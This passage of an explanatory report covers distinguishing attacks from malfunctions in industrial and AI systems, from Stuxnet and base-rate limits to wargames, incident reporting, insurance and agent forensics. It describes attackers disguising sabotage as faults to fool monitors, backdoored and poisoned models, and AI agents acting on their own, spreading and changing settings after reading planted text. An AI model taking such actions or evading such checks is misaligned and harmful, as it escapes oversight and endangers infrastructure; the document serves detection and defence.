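The attackers also limited the damage. By closing the valves for long enough, they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The code instead monitored the centrifuges closely and, in Langner's reading, aimed to strain the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps long after the attack had ended. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, similarly judged in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet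 0.5* (2013) that the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying so many that the operator became suspicious.

The later attack, from 2009, raised the speed of the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes and, about a month later, ordered them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner found that this attack simply suspended the legitimate program, although many accounts say that it too replayed recorded readings. Any screen that took its speeds from the controller would have kept showing the last normal value, which raised no suspicion because the speed was supposed to be constant.

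Natanz was a good place to hide such damage because its centrifuges often broke anyway. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials who put normal failures at up to 10 percent a year. With about 8,700 centrifuges installed at the peak, that would be up to about 870 failures a year. An attack that broke another 50 over the year would have been very hard to notice.

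Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Normal breakage would not explain so many replacements in such a short period, but that did not establish an attack. Albright and colleagues considered whether one section of the plant might have had badly made parts, but objected that this would not explain why the centrifuges had run for so long before failing. They called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but left the question open. By then, experts had analyzed much of its code and found motor frequencies that matched Iran's centrifuges. Three years later, Langner still acknowledged that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause. Analysts could work out the attackers' intent from the code, but could not use it to determine how many centrifuges the attack had broken.

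### How rare attacks are

When attacks are rare, even a good test can flag more malfunctions than attacks. Suppose a group of utilities records 1,000 anomalies, of which 10 are attacks and 990 are malfunctions. A test that flags 90 percent of the attacks and 5 percent of the malfunctions will flag 9 attacks and about 50 malfunctions, so only about 15 percent of the flagged anomalies are attacks.

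Now suppose the attackers learn to imitate faults, and the test catches only 10 percent of attacks. It flags 1 attack and the same 50 malfunctions, so about 2 percent of flagged anomalies are attacks. That is only double the 1 percent rate among all anomalies. The other 9 attacks make up almost 1 percent of the 950 unflagged anomalies, so the lack of a flag barely lowers the probability of an attack.

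People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows how much the effect limits software that searches computer logs for intruders. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the software catches all 20 and gives a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are false. If it gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expects that staff would soon ignore them all.

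The premise is easy to misuse because the right base rate depends on the event. An anomaly that would have burst the mains in the utility's oldest district deserves more suspicion than a gauge that reads zero. The 1 percent in the example is invented, and during a known campaign against the same make of controller, attacks might account for 10 percent of anomalies. About 67 percent of flags from the original test would then be attacks. Few utilities have the records to determine which figure is right, and those records list unrecognized attacks as malfunctions.

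### The limit for any test

A better test would help, but how much the evidence from attacks differs from the evidence from malfunctions limits how good any test can be. Statisticians measure this difference with the total variation distance. For any set of possible findings, such as every case in which the sensors agree and a login looks odd, an attack and a malfunction each have some probability of producing a finding in that set. The total variation distance is the largest gap between those two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if attacks and malfunctions are equally likely to produce every finding, and 1 if they never produce the same finding.

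For any test,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

The false-alarm rate is the share of malfunctions that the test flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that it doesn't flag. The proof starts from the set of findings that the test flags. Attacks produce findings in that set with probability 1 minus the miss rate, and malfunctions produce them with probability equal to the false-alarm rate. The difference between these two probabilities cannot exceed the largest difference for any set of findings.

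The table gives made-up probabilities for what the utility might find after a bad recommendation.

| Finding | After a malfunction | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors disagree, no odd login | 70% | 30% |
| Sensors disagree, odd login | 5% | 30% |
| Sensors agree, no odd login | 20% | 20% |
| Sensors agree, odd login | 5% | 20% |

The sensors agree in 40 percent of attacks and 25 percent of malfunctions. The distance is 0.15, so the two error rates of any test that uses only the sensors must add up to at least 85 percent. If the engineers also check the logins, the distance rises to 0.40, because 50 percent of attacks and 10 percent of malfunctions come with an odd login. The best test then flags every odd login as an attack. It misses half of the attacks and raises a false alarm on a tenth of the malfunctions, so its error rates add up to 60 percent.

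Neither more computing power nor a better method of analysis can beat the limit while the evidence stays the same. An attacker who imitated faults perfectly would reduce the distance to 0. The two error rates would then add up to at least 100 percent, so no test would do better than flagging cases at random. New evidence can increase the distance but never reduce it, because the engineers can ignore whatever does not help.

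### The traces that attackers leave

To look exactly like an accident, an attack would have to imitate one in everything an investigator might examine. Real attackers make mistakes, repeat themselves, and leave traces in networks and accounts, so the difficulty of telling an attack from an accident is a matter of degree.

Stuxnet supports this reply. Its early version was hard to distinguish from a legitimate project file for Siemens controllers. The later version spread using several previously unknown Windows flaws and stolen digital certificates, which made it stand out as malware. A small Belarusian security company found it in 2010. The attackers had also left the unused code for the pressure attack in this version, which Langner calls by far the best evidence for identifying the target. Infected supervisory computers contacted the controllers every five seconds for data that no legitimate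 program used, and this traffic was impossible to miss in a laboratory. The rotor attack recurred about once a month, and the sound of 164 or more centrifuges slowing down together should have been audible in the hall.

The attackers at Petro Rabigh had a similar problem when their own malware shut the refinery down twice. Investigators found remote logins and unusual traffic on their second attempt. In both cases the physical damage or shutdown was ambiguous, but the computers held evidence that a worn part could not have produced.

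Experiments also suggest that combining the two kinds of evidence helps distinguish faults from attacks. *CyPhERS* (2023) tested a system that monitors both network traffic and physical measurements in a process with tanks, pumps and valves. The system could tell broken pumps and valves from attacks that altered messages between devices, and could usually identify the affected equipment. Three detectors tested for comparison noticed many of the same anomalies but could not show that a cyberattack had caused them. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026), which covers small power sources connected to the grid, finds that methods based on physical measurements alone are inadequate, and combines measurements with computer logs in five case studies of faults and attacks. These are small tests with attacks that the researchers chose,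 so they show that the combination can work, but not how often it would work against a careful intruder.

A second source of evidence can also raise the probability that a flagged event is an attack. In the original example, 15 percent of flagged events were attacks. Suppose the engineers add a second test, based on account records, that also flags 90 percent of attacks and 5 percent of malfunctions. If its errors are independent of the first test's, both tests will flag about 8 attacks and between 2 and 3 malfunctions, so an event that both flag has about a 77 percent probability of being an attack. If both tests rely on the same historian, their errors are not independent, and an intruder who can edit that historian may be able to defeat both.

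This makes the reply convincing for plants that have network and account records, and for attackers who need to break in. It is less convincing for an insider with a valid account, or for a supplier who tampers with the model before delivery, because neither has to do anything unusual inside the plant. The fictional utility has a list of logins, but it did not keep the data that reached its AI. That data could have shown whether the low pressure reading came from the sensor or appeared between the sensor and the AI.

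The known cases are also a biased sample, because they would not include attackers who made no mistakes. The early version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007, according to Symantec. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal that year, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks it might never have been identified without the cruder version that followed.

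## What must be decided before the cause is known

Investigators needed about two months to recognize the Triton attack and nearly eleven months to explain the Iberian blackout. Many decisions can't wait that long. On the morning after the 11 bar recommendation, the fictional utility's manager has to decide whether to cut the supplier's connection, warn other utilities, call the police and notify the insurer. Governments face the same problem with more at stake, and a response that suits one cause may be dangerous if the real cause is another.

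### The RAND exercises

The research organization RAND has tested how people handle this problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 7 were current or former senior officials, 10 were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The groups varied widely in makeup. One consisted entirely of people with government experience, while another had one government staff member and 11 analysts.

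In the first half, participants learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had acted on their own, for unknown reasons, and were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories. The apparent attack was an unwanted autonomous action, as in the real Hugging Face intrusion a year later.

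In all four runs, participants first tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the answer determined how to treat China. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the two countries would have to cooperate even more closely to lock down their networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for that kind of help.

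Participants also looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense whatever the cause. They proposed strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. But they expected emergency measures to have large side effects on the economy and society, and did not know how large. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems at short notice, since private companies own most of these systems.

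A simple calculation shows why these actions are different. Let p be the probability that China was responsible. Suppose that mobilizing against China prevents harm worth 10 units if it was responsible and causes harm worth 90 if it was not. Mobilizing is then worthwhile only if

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 90

which means that p must be above 90 percent. If waiting is more dangerous, so that mobilizing prevents harm worth 90, the threshold falls to 50 percent. Isolating a compromised data center does more good than harm under every cause, so officials can do it without estimating p at all.

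Participants wanted better ways to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional. Even when an agent's owner is easy to identify, the owner may not have ordered what the agent did. Smith and colleagues suggest that a government team that analyzes AI models quickly could do both. Participants noted that such a team might need help from AI companies, which have most of the expertise.

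### What such exercises can show

The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what a government would do. There were only four runs, and two thirds of the participants were analysts. RAND's staff drew the findings from notes on the discussions and adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. They also chose to emphasize the loss of control over AI, so the rogue agents in the scenario are not evidence of how likely such an event is. In the second half, the participants were given the correct answer, which real officials might never get.

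Many exercises remove uncertainty about the attacker from the start. The Cipher Brief describes a game whose designers gave the intelligence agencies high confidence in their findings so that doubts about the culprit wouldn't distract players from choosing a response. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) acknowledges that the game's designers sacrificed realism by naming the attacker in every case. Such games can test a plan for retaliation but not how officials behave when they don't know whom to retaliate against.

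### The CSIS exercises

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (2025), by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, describes three games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Experts from government, industry and research played cabinet members after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. The researchers varied how confidently the attack was attributed, and at the end they asked each player whether the country was at war.

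| Suspected attacker | Target | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | Said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power grid | A few, indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Chicago water plant | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

The share who said yes rose with confidence, but so did the number of deaths, and Iran was also the weakest opponent. In the China game, a blockade of Taiwan had already begun, and participants factored it into their answers. The groups were also small. If it made no difference whether participants got the Russia or the Iran scenario, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 18 percent of the time. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the variables, and propose 30 to 40 more games to do so.

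In the Russia game, one private security firm blamed the Russian government and another blamed activist hackers. One participant described the dilemma as having to "hurry up and wait". Some participants wanted to accuse Russia publicly despite the conflicting reports, because a slow response might invite further attacks. Others didn't see how they could ask allies to support retaliation on such weak evidence.

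The CSIS participants did not ask what the attacker had intended, and when the researchers raised the question, most said it did not matter. The CSIS scenarios described hostile states during international crises, and each presented the damage as the result of a cyberattack, so only the attacker's identity was in doubt. Participants could hold a state responsible for poisoning a city's water without knowing how many deaths it had intended. This reasoning doesn't apply if a control system may have broken down by itself, so the finding does not contradict the RAND participants' request for a way to tell accident from intent.

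*Defense through Offense*, Harding's (2026) testimony to Congress, proposes to reduce such hesitation by having the United States announce that it will assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure has destructive intent and respond accordingly. Harding argues that weak responses have taught opponents that such attacks have few consequences for them. The rule would make it harder for an attacker to escape punishment by pretending to have meant no harm, but officials would still have to establish that an attack had taken place and who was behind it. At Oldsmar, a government that had promised a severe response would have been under pressure to act for the 26 months before the FBI said it could not confirm an attack.

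### Three routes to escalation

In *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a 2023 brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim describe three ways AI failures could make a military crisis worse.

An operation that uses AI, or interferes with an opponent's AI, can cause failures that its planners did not expect. Suppose a country corrupts the model that schedules its opponent's military trains, intending to delay them for a day as a limited signal. If the opponent also uses that model to route hospital supplies, patients may die, and the opponent would see this as an attack on hospitals. CSET calls this accidental escalation.

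An AI system that is insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to its task can mislead the people it advises into taking a step that seems defensive to them but aggressive to the other side. This is called inadvertent escalation. Warning systems without AI can create the same danger. In 1983, a Soviet system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved many more missiles.

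Finding that someone has tampered with a system can be dangerous even if the system has not failed. Suppose an air force finds a backdoor in the model that guides its missile defenses while war seems close. It doesn't know how many other models are affected, and no inspection can rule out more backdoors with certainty. Its leaders may decide to strike while they still trust their remaining weapons. The strike would be a deliberate escalation, provoked by a backdoor that the opponent may have planted only as a precaution.

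These scenarios are based on reasoning, not on real crises, but there is some experimental evidence on whether leaders act out of fear that their systems are compromised. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study based on wargames, found that vulnerabilities in a country's own systems were less dangerous than overconfidence in its ability to hack the opponent, which encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the opponent's nuclear forces. Vulnerabilities mattered mainly because they encouraged leaders to delegate the launch decision in advance or automate it. The games concerned nuclear weapons, so the result may not carry over to other military AI, but it suggests that unforeseen cascades deserve at least as much attention as panic after leaders discover a compromise.

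CSET recommends that the United States commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is high. Such a promise would be hard to verify because an attack can look like a malfunction. The victim of an attack might never know that the promise had been broken, and a country whose system had only malfunctioned could accuse another country that had kept its word.

### Reasons to misreport the cause

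Officials who can't determine the cause may have to rely on what others tell them, and those people often have an interest in the answer. An attacker gains when an attack looks like a fault, because the victim searches for a broken part, does not retaliate and may leave the entry point open. Even doubt about the cause can help the attacker. In July 2026, members of Congress defended the United States in an exercise in which an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past operations played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent first attacked ports and then the AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, including its training data and inputs. The aim was to slow the movement of American forces to Taiwan while keeping the situation ambiguous. The game reflects its designers' ideas about Chinese strategy, so it shows that the tactic is plausible but not that China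 has adopted it.

Victims can have reasons to call an incident either an attack or a malfunction. A utility that reports a malfunction avoids admitting that its security failed and may avoid an investigation. If its maintenance was poor, it may prefer to blame a skilled attacker. AI suppliers would usually rather hear that someone attacked their product than that it was defective. A government may call an attack a malfunction to avoid public pressure to retaliate, or call a malfunction an attack to justify action it already wanted to take.

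India's accidental missile launch in March 2022, which did not involve AI, shows how much can depend on whether others believe a country that says an incident was an accident. A BrahMos missile took off from Sirsa in northern India and came down in a thinly populated area near Mian Channu in Pakistan. Nobody was hurt. India said the launch was an accident, but CNAS's *Time to Act* (2023) notes fears that Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, as India does, might respond in kind.

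India first blamed the missile launch on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own. In August 2022, the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers and attributed the launch to their failure to follow procedures. The launch was unintended in both accounts, so it was still a malfunction in the broad sense, but India now blamed people instead of equipment. There is no public evidence that India fired the missile to test Pakistan's defenses, but a country that had done so would also have called it an accident.

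The statement alone was therefore weak evidence. Suppose Pakistan had considered an accident and a deliberate test equally likely, and that India would announce an accident 95 percent of the time after a real one and 80 percent of the time after a test. The announcement would raise the probability of an accident only from 50 to 54 percent. If India would agree to a joint investigation after 40 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of tests, its agreement alone would raise the probability from 50 to 89 percent. These numbers are invented, but agreeing to an investigation that could expose a lie is stronger evidence than a denial, which a liar can make without risk. An investigation might also require an honest state to show a rival how its missiles work.

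Eight months later, a missile exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów, near Ukraine, during heavy Russian bombardment. CNAS describes fears that NATO might find itself at war. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders thought it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defense missile, although Ukraine disputed this. The allies had radar data and wreckage, so they did not have to rely on Russia's or Ukraine's word. After a suspected failure of military AI, the equivalent evidence would be the model and its inputs, which the owner has good reason to keep secret.

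### Responsibility for a misdirected weapon

The cause can also determine who is legally responsible. Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to destroy missile launchers. The opponent paints a pattern on the road that makes the drone mistake a passing bus for a launcher, and the drone fires. Under the laws of war, an attack is an act of violence, and the attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm. The opponent deliberately made the drone fail, but it is not obvious that the opponent attacked the bus in this legal sense.

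Deceiving an enemy is normally lawful. If a smokescreen causes a guided bomb to miss and hit a house, the side that dropped the bomb is still the attacker. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, argues that this rule does not always suit AI, because the side using the weapon may be unable to see an adversarial input, and the opponent who made it can be better able to foresee the harm.

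The Oslo Manual, a statement by legal experts that does not bind states, assigns an attacker's duties to anyone who interferes with a weapon in order to choose its targets, hit civilians or make it strike indiscriminately. It does not assign them to someone who could merely foresee indiscriminate strikes. Kwik would extend them to anyone who interferes with a weapon when harm is reasonably foreseeable. The table applies this proposal to the drone.

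| What the opponent wants the drone to do | Does the opponent become an attacker? |
|---|---|
| Fire at its own side | Yes |
| Fire at civilians | Yes |
| Fire at things that are not targets, whatever they are | If the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook the opponent's soldiers | Usually not |
| Become less accurate in general | If the harm was reasonably foreseeable |

Someone who poisons a model's training data usually can't foresee where the army will use the model months later, so Kwik considers poisoning less likely to count as an attack. A backdoor is more likely to count, because the person who triggers it controls when and where the model fails. Either way, the army that uses the drone must keep checking that it works reliably and stop using it if it endangers civilians.

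The proposal closes a gap, but it can be applied only once the cause is known. A court would first have to establish that the painted pattern, not poor training, made the drone fire at the bus, and then decide what the opponent could have foreseen. Kwik warns that uncertainty about the law could let each side call the other the attacker, and uncertainty about the cause makes this easier. If nobody interfered, as the published accounts of the Minab strike suggest, the attacker's duties remain with the side that fired.

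### Duties to report an incident

The fictional utility also has to decide whom to tell, and separate laws cover cyber incidents and AI incidents. In the United States, Congress passed a general reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but it depends on a rule that CISA has not yet put into force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under White House review on November 10, 2026, more than a year after the legal deadline. Once the rule takes effect, covered organizations will have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

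The 72-hour reporting period starts when the organization reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. A utility that mistakes a break-in for a sensor fault therefore has nothing to report, and a utility that wants to avoid reporting has a reason not to investigate closely. CISA's new voluntary form, introduced on November 9, includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. These questions help connect related attacks, but they give little guidance to an operator who can't tell whether there was an attack.

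Electricity companies already have two binding federal reporting requirements with different thresholds, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. They report to the Department of Energy and, under the grid's security standards, to CISA and the industry's information-sharing center. The security standards concern cyber incidents, while the Energy Department's form also covers large power outages, whatever their cause. Companies filed 16 reports in the first four years of the current security standard, and none met the definition of a reportable incident. This could mean that serious attacks were rare, that the threshold was high or that companies had mistaken some attacks for malfunctions.

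The European Union's NIS2 directive, which covers energy and drinking water among other sectors, requires an organization to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The warning must state, where applicable, whether the organization suspects a malicious act. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later must give the likely root cause. The organization can therefore report a suspicion before it knows the cause and correct it later.

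Mainly the companies that develop AI are required to report AI incidents. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers some thefts of a model and some cases in which developers lose control of one, so it is not limited to one kind of cause. But it would not apply to the small predictive model that schedules the utility's pumps. The EU's AI Act places a broader reporting duty on makers of high-risk systems, including safety components in water and electricity supply, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the main rules for such systems.

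If a flaw in the model led the utility's AI to recommend 11 bar, the operator might have no duty in the United States to report it as either a cyber incident or an AI incident. Other utilities using the same model would learn of the flaw only if the utility or the supplier chose to tell them.

### Merck and the war exclusion

An insurance payout can depend on what caused a loss and who was behind it. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It disabled about 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered all risks except those specifically excluded. The policies excluded hostile or warlike action by a government or its agents. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and Merck's insurers refused to pay.

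Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, first in 2021 and again on appeal in 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required some connection to military action, so it did not apply to a cyberattack on a civilian company through accounting software, even if a government had launched it. The judges could therefore decide the case without determining who had released NotPetya. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

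Insurers have since tried to write clearer exclusions. From March 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market in London required its members' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from the most serious state-backed attacks. The policies also had to specify how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. Under some model clauses, a government's public attribution carries weight, and until there is one, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible. A statement that a government makes for diplomatic reasons could therefore decide whether a company gets paid.

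Suppose the operator had accepted the 11 bar recommendation and the old mains had burst. The utility might have one insurance policy for equipment breakdowns and another for cyberattacks that excludes attacks by states. The first would cover the damage if a worn-out sensor had caused it, and the second would cover it if a criminal had sent a false reading. If a foreign government had sent the same reading, the damage might not be covered under either policy. If an AI agent had raised the pressure on its own initiative, each insurer could argue that the other should cover the loss.

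## Finding the cause, and responding safely without it

The fictional utility has to find out what produced the 11 bar recommendation, because its insurers will ask. The town needs water while the engineers investigate, so the utility also has to run its pumps in a way that is safe whatever the cause.

### Preserving the evidence

Some evidence disappears within minutes. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. Their list starts with the memory of the AI's processors, which the next request may overwrite, and the model's exact input, which is usually lost unless the software logs it. Network traffic and the host computer's memory come next, followed by logs, stored documents and records of an agent's actions. The model file and the training data last longest. They call the procedure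 a first scaffold and have not tested it across real investigations.

The party that notices the harm can often capture the short-lived evidence only if it set up recording in advance. The supplier usually holds the durable evidence, which may explain the most, but it may update its model and lose the version that caused the harm before anyone examines it. The utility should therefore call the supplier first and ask it to preserve its copies of the model and the training data unchanged.

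The engineers disconnect the AI's computer from the network but leave it switched on, because cutting the power would clear its memory. Schneider said the controller at Petro Rabigh lost its memory this way. They first copy the memory, recent network traffic and logs, then the historian and the model file. For each copy, they calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and record who handles the copy.

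### The investigation at the water utility

Suppose the historian shows that pressure in the old district fell from 5 bar to 1.9 at 2:35 a.m. and returned to normal at 3:10. The table shows the engineers' next steps.

| Step | Finding | Less likely now | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the stored inputs | 11 bar again | Someone altered the figure on the screen | False readings, a real loss of pressure, a flawed or altered model |
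| Run them on the previous model | 11 bar again | A bad or malicious last update | The same, with any flaw or backdoor older than the update |
| Check independent sensors | Flow and tank level were normal | A burst main, a fire, a change in the town's water use | A faulty sensor, a falsified reading |
| Trace data and updates | Nobody changed the sensor's scale; the model file matches the supplier's | A swapped file, a calibration error | Poisoning before delivery, a dishonest supplier |
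| Review accounts and network records | Nothing unusual | An intrusion through a monitored route | An insider, someone at the sensor itself, an unmonitored route |

Nobody kept the data that reached the AI, so the engineers have to rebuild the input from the historian, the demand forecast and the electricity price. The pump model always gives the same output for the same input, so the first rerun shows that these values are enough to produce 11 bar. A result of 5 bar would have meant that the AI received different input that night, that someone altered its output, or that someone has changed the historian since. Without a copy of the original input, the engineers could not have told which.

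They then replace only the low reading, using 5 bar instead, and the model recommends 5.2 bar, so the original recommendation depended on that reading. The model is also faulty, because no reading should lead it to recommend 11 bar for pipes rated at 7.

The previous version of the model is called "known good" only because it had caused no trouble. If that version had recommended 5 bar, suspicion would have moved to the update, which could have contained poisoned records, a substituted file or a mistake by the supplier.

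The independent sensors do the most to narrow down what happened. If the pressure had really dropped by 3 bar, flow would have surged and the tank level would have fallen. Neither happened, so the pressure reading was false for 35 minutes. By morning it matched a technician's portable gauge, which is consistent with either a loose connection or an intruder who had stopped. The controller's own log also recorded the false value of 1.9 bar, so the error probably arose at the sensor or on its line, not in the historian. A bench test found corrosion in the connector, which makes a malfunction more likely but can't show that the corrosion caused that night's reading.

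The account records also show that the utility's AI assistant changed nothing, which makes an unwanted autonomous action unlikely. In the made-up figures used earlier, engineers investigating a bad recommendation found disagreeing sensors and no odd login in 70 percent of malfunctions and 30 percent of attacks. If the engineers here had first put the chance of an attack at 10 percent, they would now put it at a little under 5 percent. That is low enough to replace the connector and switch the AI back on with a pressure limit in place, but the engineers should keep the copies.

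### Rerunning an agent

An agent's failure is harder to rerun, because the agent changes its surroundings as it works and its tools may behave randomly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether restarting from a saved state leads to the same events. In their simulated tasks, tools sometimes failed at random, and a fixed program made the decisions instead of a language model.

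The researchers saved 24 states and restored five identical copies of each. When they controlled the random numbers, the copies agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every rerun matched the original. An investigator who compares reruns only with each other can therefore reach a wrong conclusion without noticing. The final result was the same every time, so checking it would not have revealed the differences.

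Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should rerun the agent with only that item changed. Suppose the utility's assistant raised an alarm limit after reading a supplier's bulletin. The engineers can restore the assistant to the moment before the change and replace the bulletin with harmless text of the same length. If the assistant raises the limit in 30 of 50 reruns with the bulletin and in none of 50 with the harmless text, the bulletin very probably caused the change. They can also present the same words as coming from an operator, to test whether the assistant responded to the content or its apparent source. Exact reruns may be impossible if the model runs on a provider's computers, so the engineers would have to compare rates over many runs, as in this example.

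Even a convincing result does not show whether the supplier wrote a careless sentence or an attacker forged one. Records of where a text came from may not show this either. *AgentSentry* (2026) points out that harmless and malicious content can enter through the same authorized tool and leave similar traces, so the content's route does not establish whether the user authorized the action.

### Records to keep before a failure

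All of these steps depend on records kept beforehand. In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to inventory their AI components and everything that relies on them. Operators should log each component's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and define a known good state so they can tell when to restore a system from backup.

The guidance also recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If the utility's assistant changes an alarm limit through an operator's account, the log will show that the operator changed it. The engineers then can't tell an unwanted autonomous action from a typing mistake or the use of a stolen password.

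An inventory of components is useful when an operator learns of a flaw from someone else. CISA suggests that operators require a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product, and ask where the supplier hosts its models. Thapa and colleagues propose a version for AI that lists a system's dependencies. If a supplier announces that a library is faulty, the utility can look up whether its pump AI uses it. CISA also wants suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that an AI can give improper advice. One such notice could be more useful to 40 utilities with the same pump model than 40 separate investigations.

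Agents need fuller records because they use many tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component by default. Each entry should have a timestamp, anonymized user and session identifiers, and a component identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that both the company that deploys an agent and the providers of its tools keep logs. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion needed records from both sides.

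Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned. The Act applies in stages, and a requirement to keep logs does not ensure that an affected plant can get them from its supplier.

A useful record for the pump AI would contain the exact input, the recommendation, the hash of the model file, the time and the operator's decision. The utility should keep the record on a system that the AI's account cannot edit.

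### How often diagnosis finds the right step

Someone still has to read the logs, and an agent can produce a great many. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents cooperate to answer real-world questions. For each failure, human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. The three experts spent 84 hours on this, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the cases.

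The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time. A different method was best at finding the decisive step, and it was right 14.2 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. But an investigator may not need the exact step, and on the longer and more complex set of logs, one method came within five steps of it 43 percent of the time.

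Newer models do much better on the same failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models. They identified the decisive step in 43 to 52 percent of short logs (9 steps on average) and 25 to 39 percent of long ones (29 steps on average), and the right agent in 57 to 82 percent of cases. The study also found that small models' internal activity contains information missing from their answers. When asked for the decisive step in short logs, a model with 7 billion parameters was right at most 14 percent of the time, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity was right 48 percent of the time.

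Training a system for this task gives similar results. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 45.4 percent on the short logs and 33.3 percent on the long ones. Its method reached 91.4 percent on another collection, but researchers had inserted those errors on purpose and the method had trained on similar cases. A utility facing a new kind of failure would have no similar cases to train on.

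Better records also help. The most direct evidence that logging inputs is worth the effort comes from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared diagnosis from complete records with diagnosis from the agents' outputs alone, using its own set of 220 failures. Complete records, which include each agent's inputs and configuration, raised accuracy in identifying the step at fault from 17 to 30 percent, and the agent at fault from 54 to 66 percent. The ability to rerun the system raised accuracy for the step to 33 percent. Chen, Wang and colleagues also judged that in at least 21 percent of the failures collected by Zhang and colleagues, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs.

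The scores need to be read with care. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that on three sets of failures, a rule that always blames the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time without reading the log. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and the label marked the point where it did. In the paper's main collection, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11 percent, so an investigator may be looking for a single decisive step when there isn't one.

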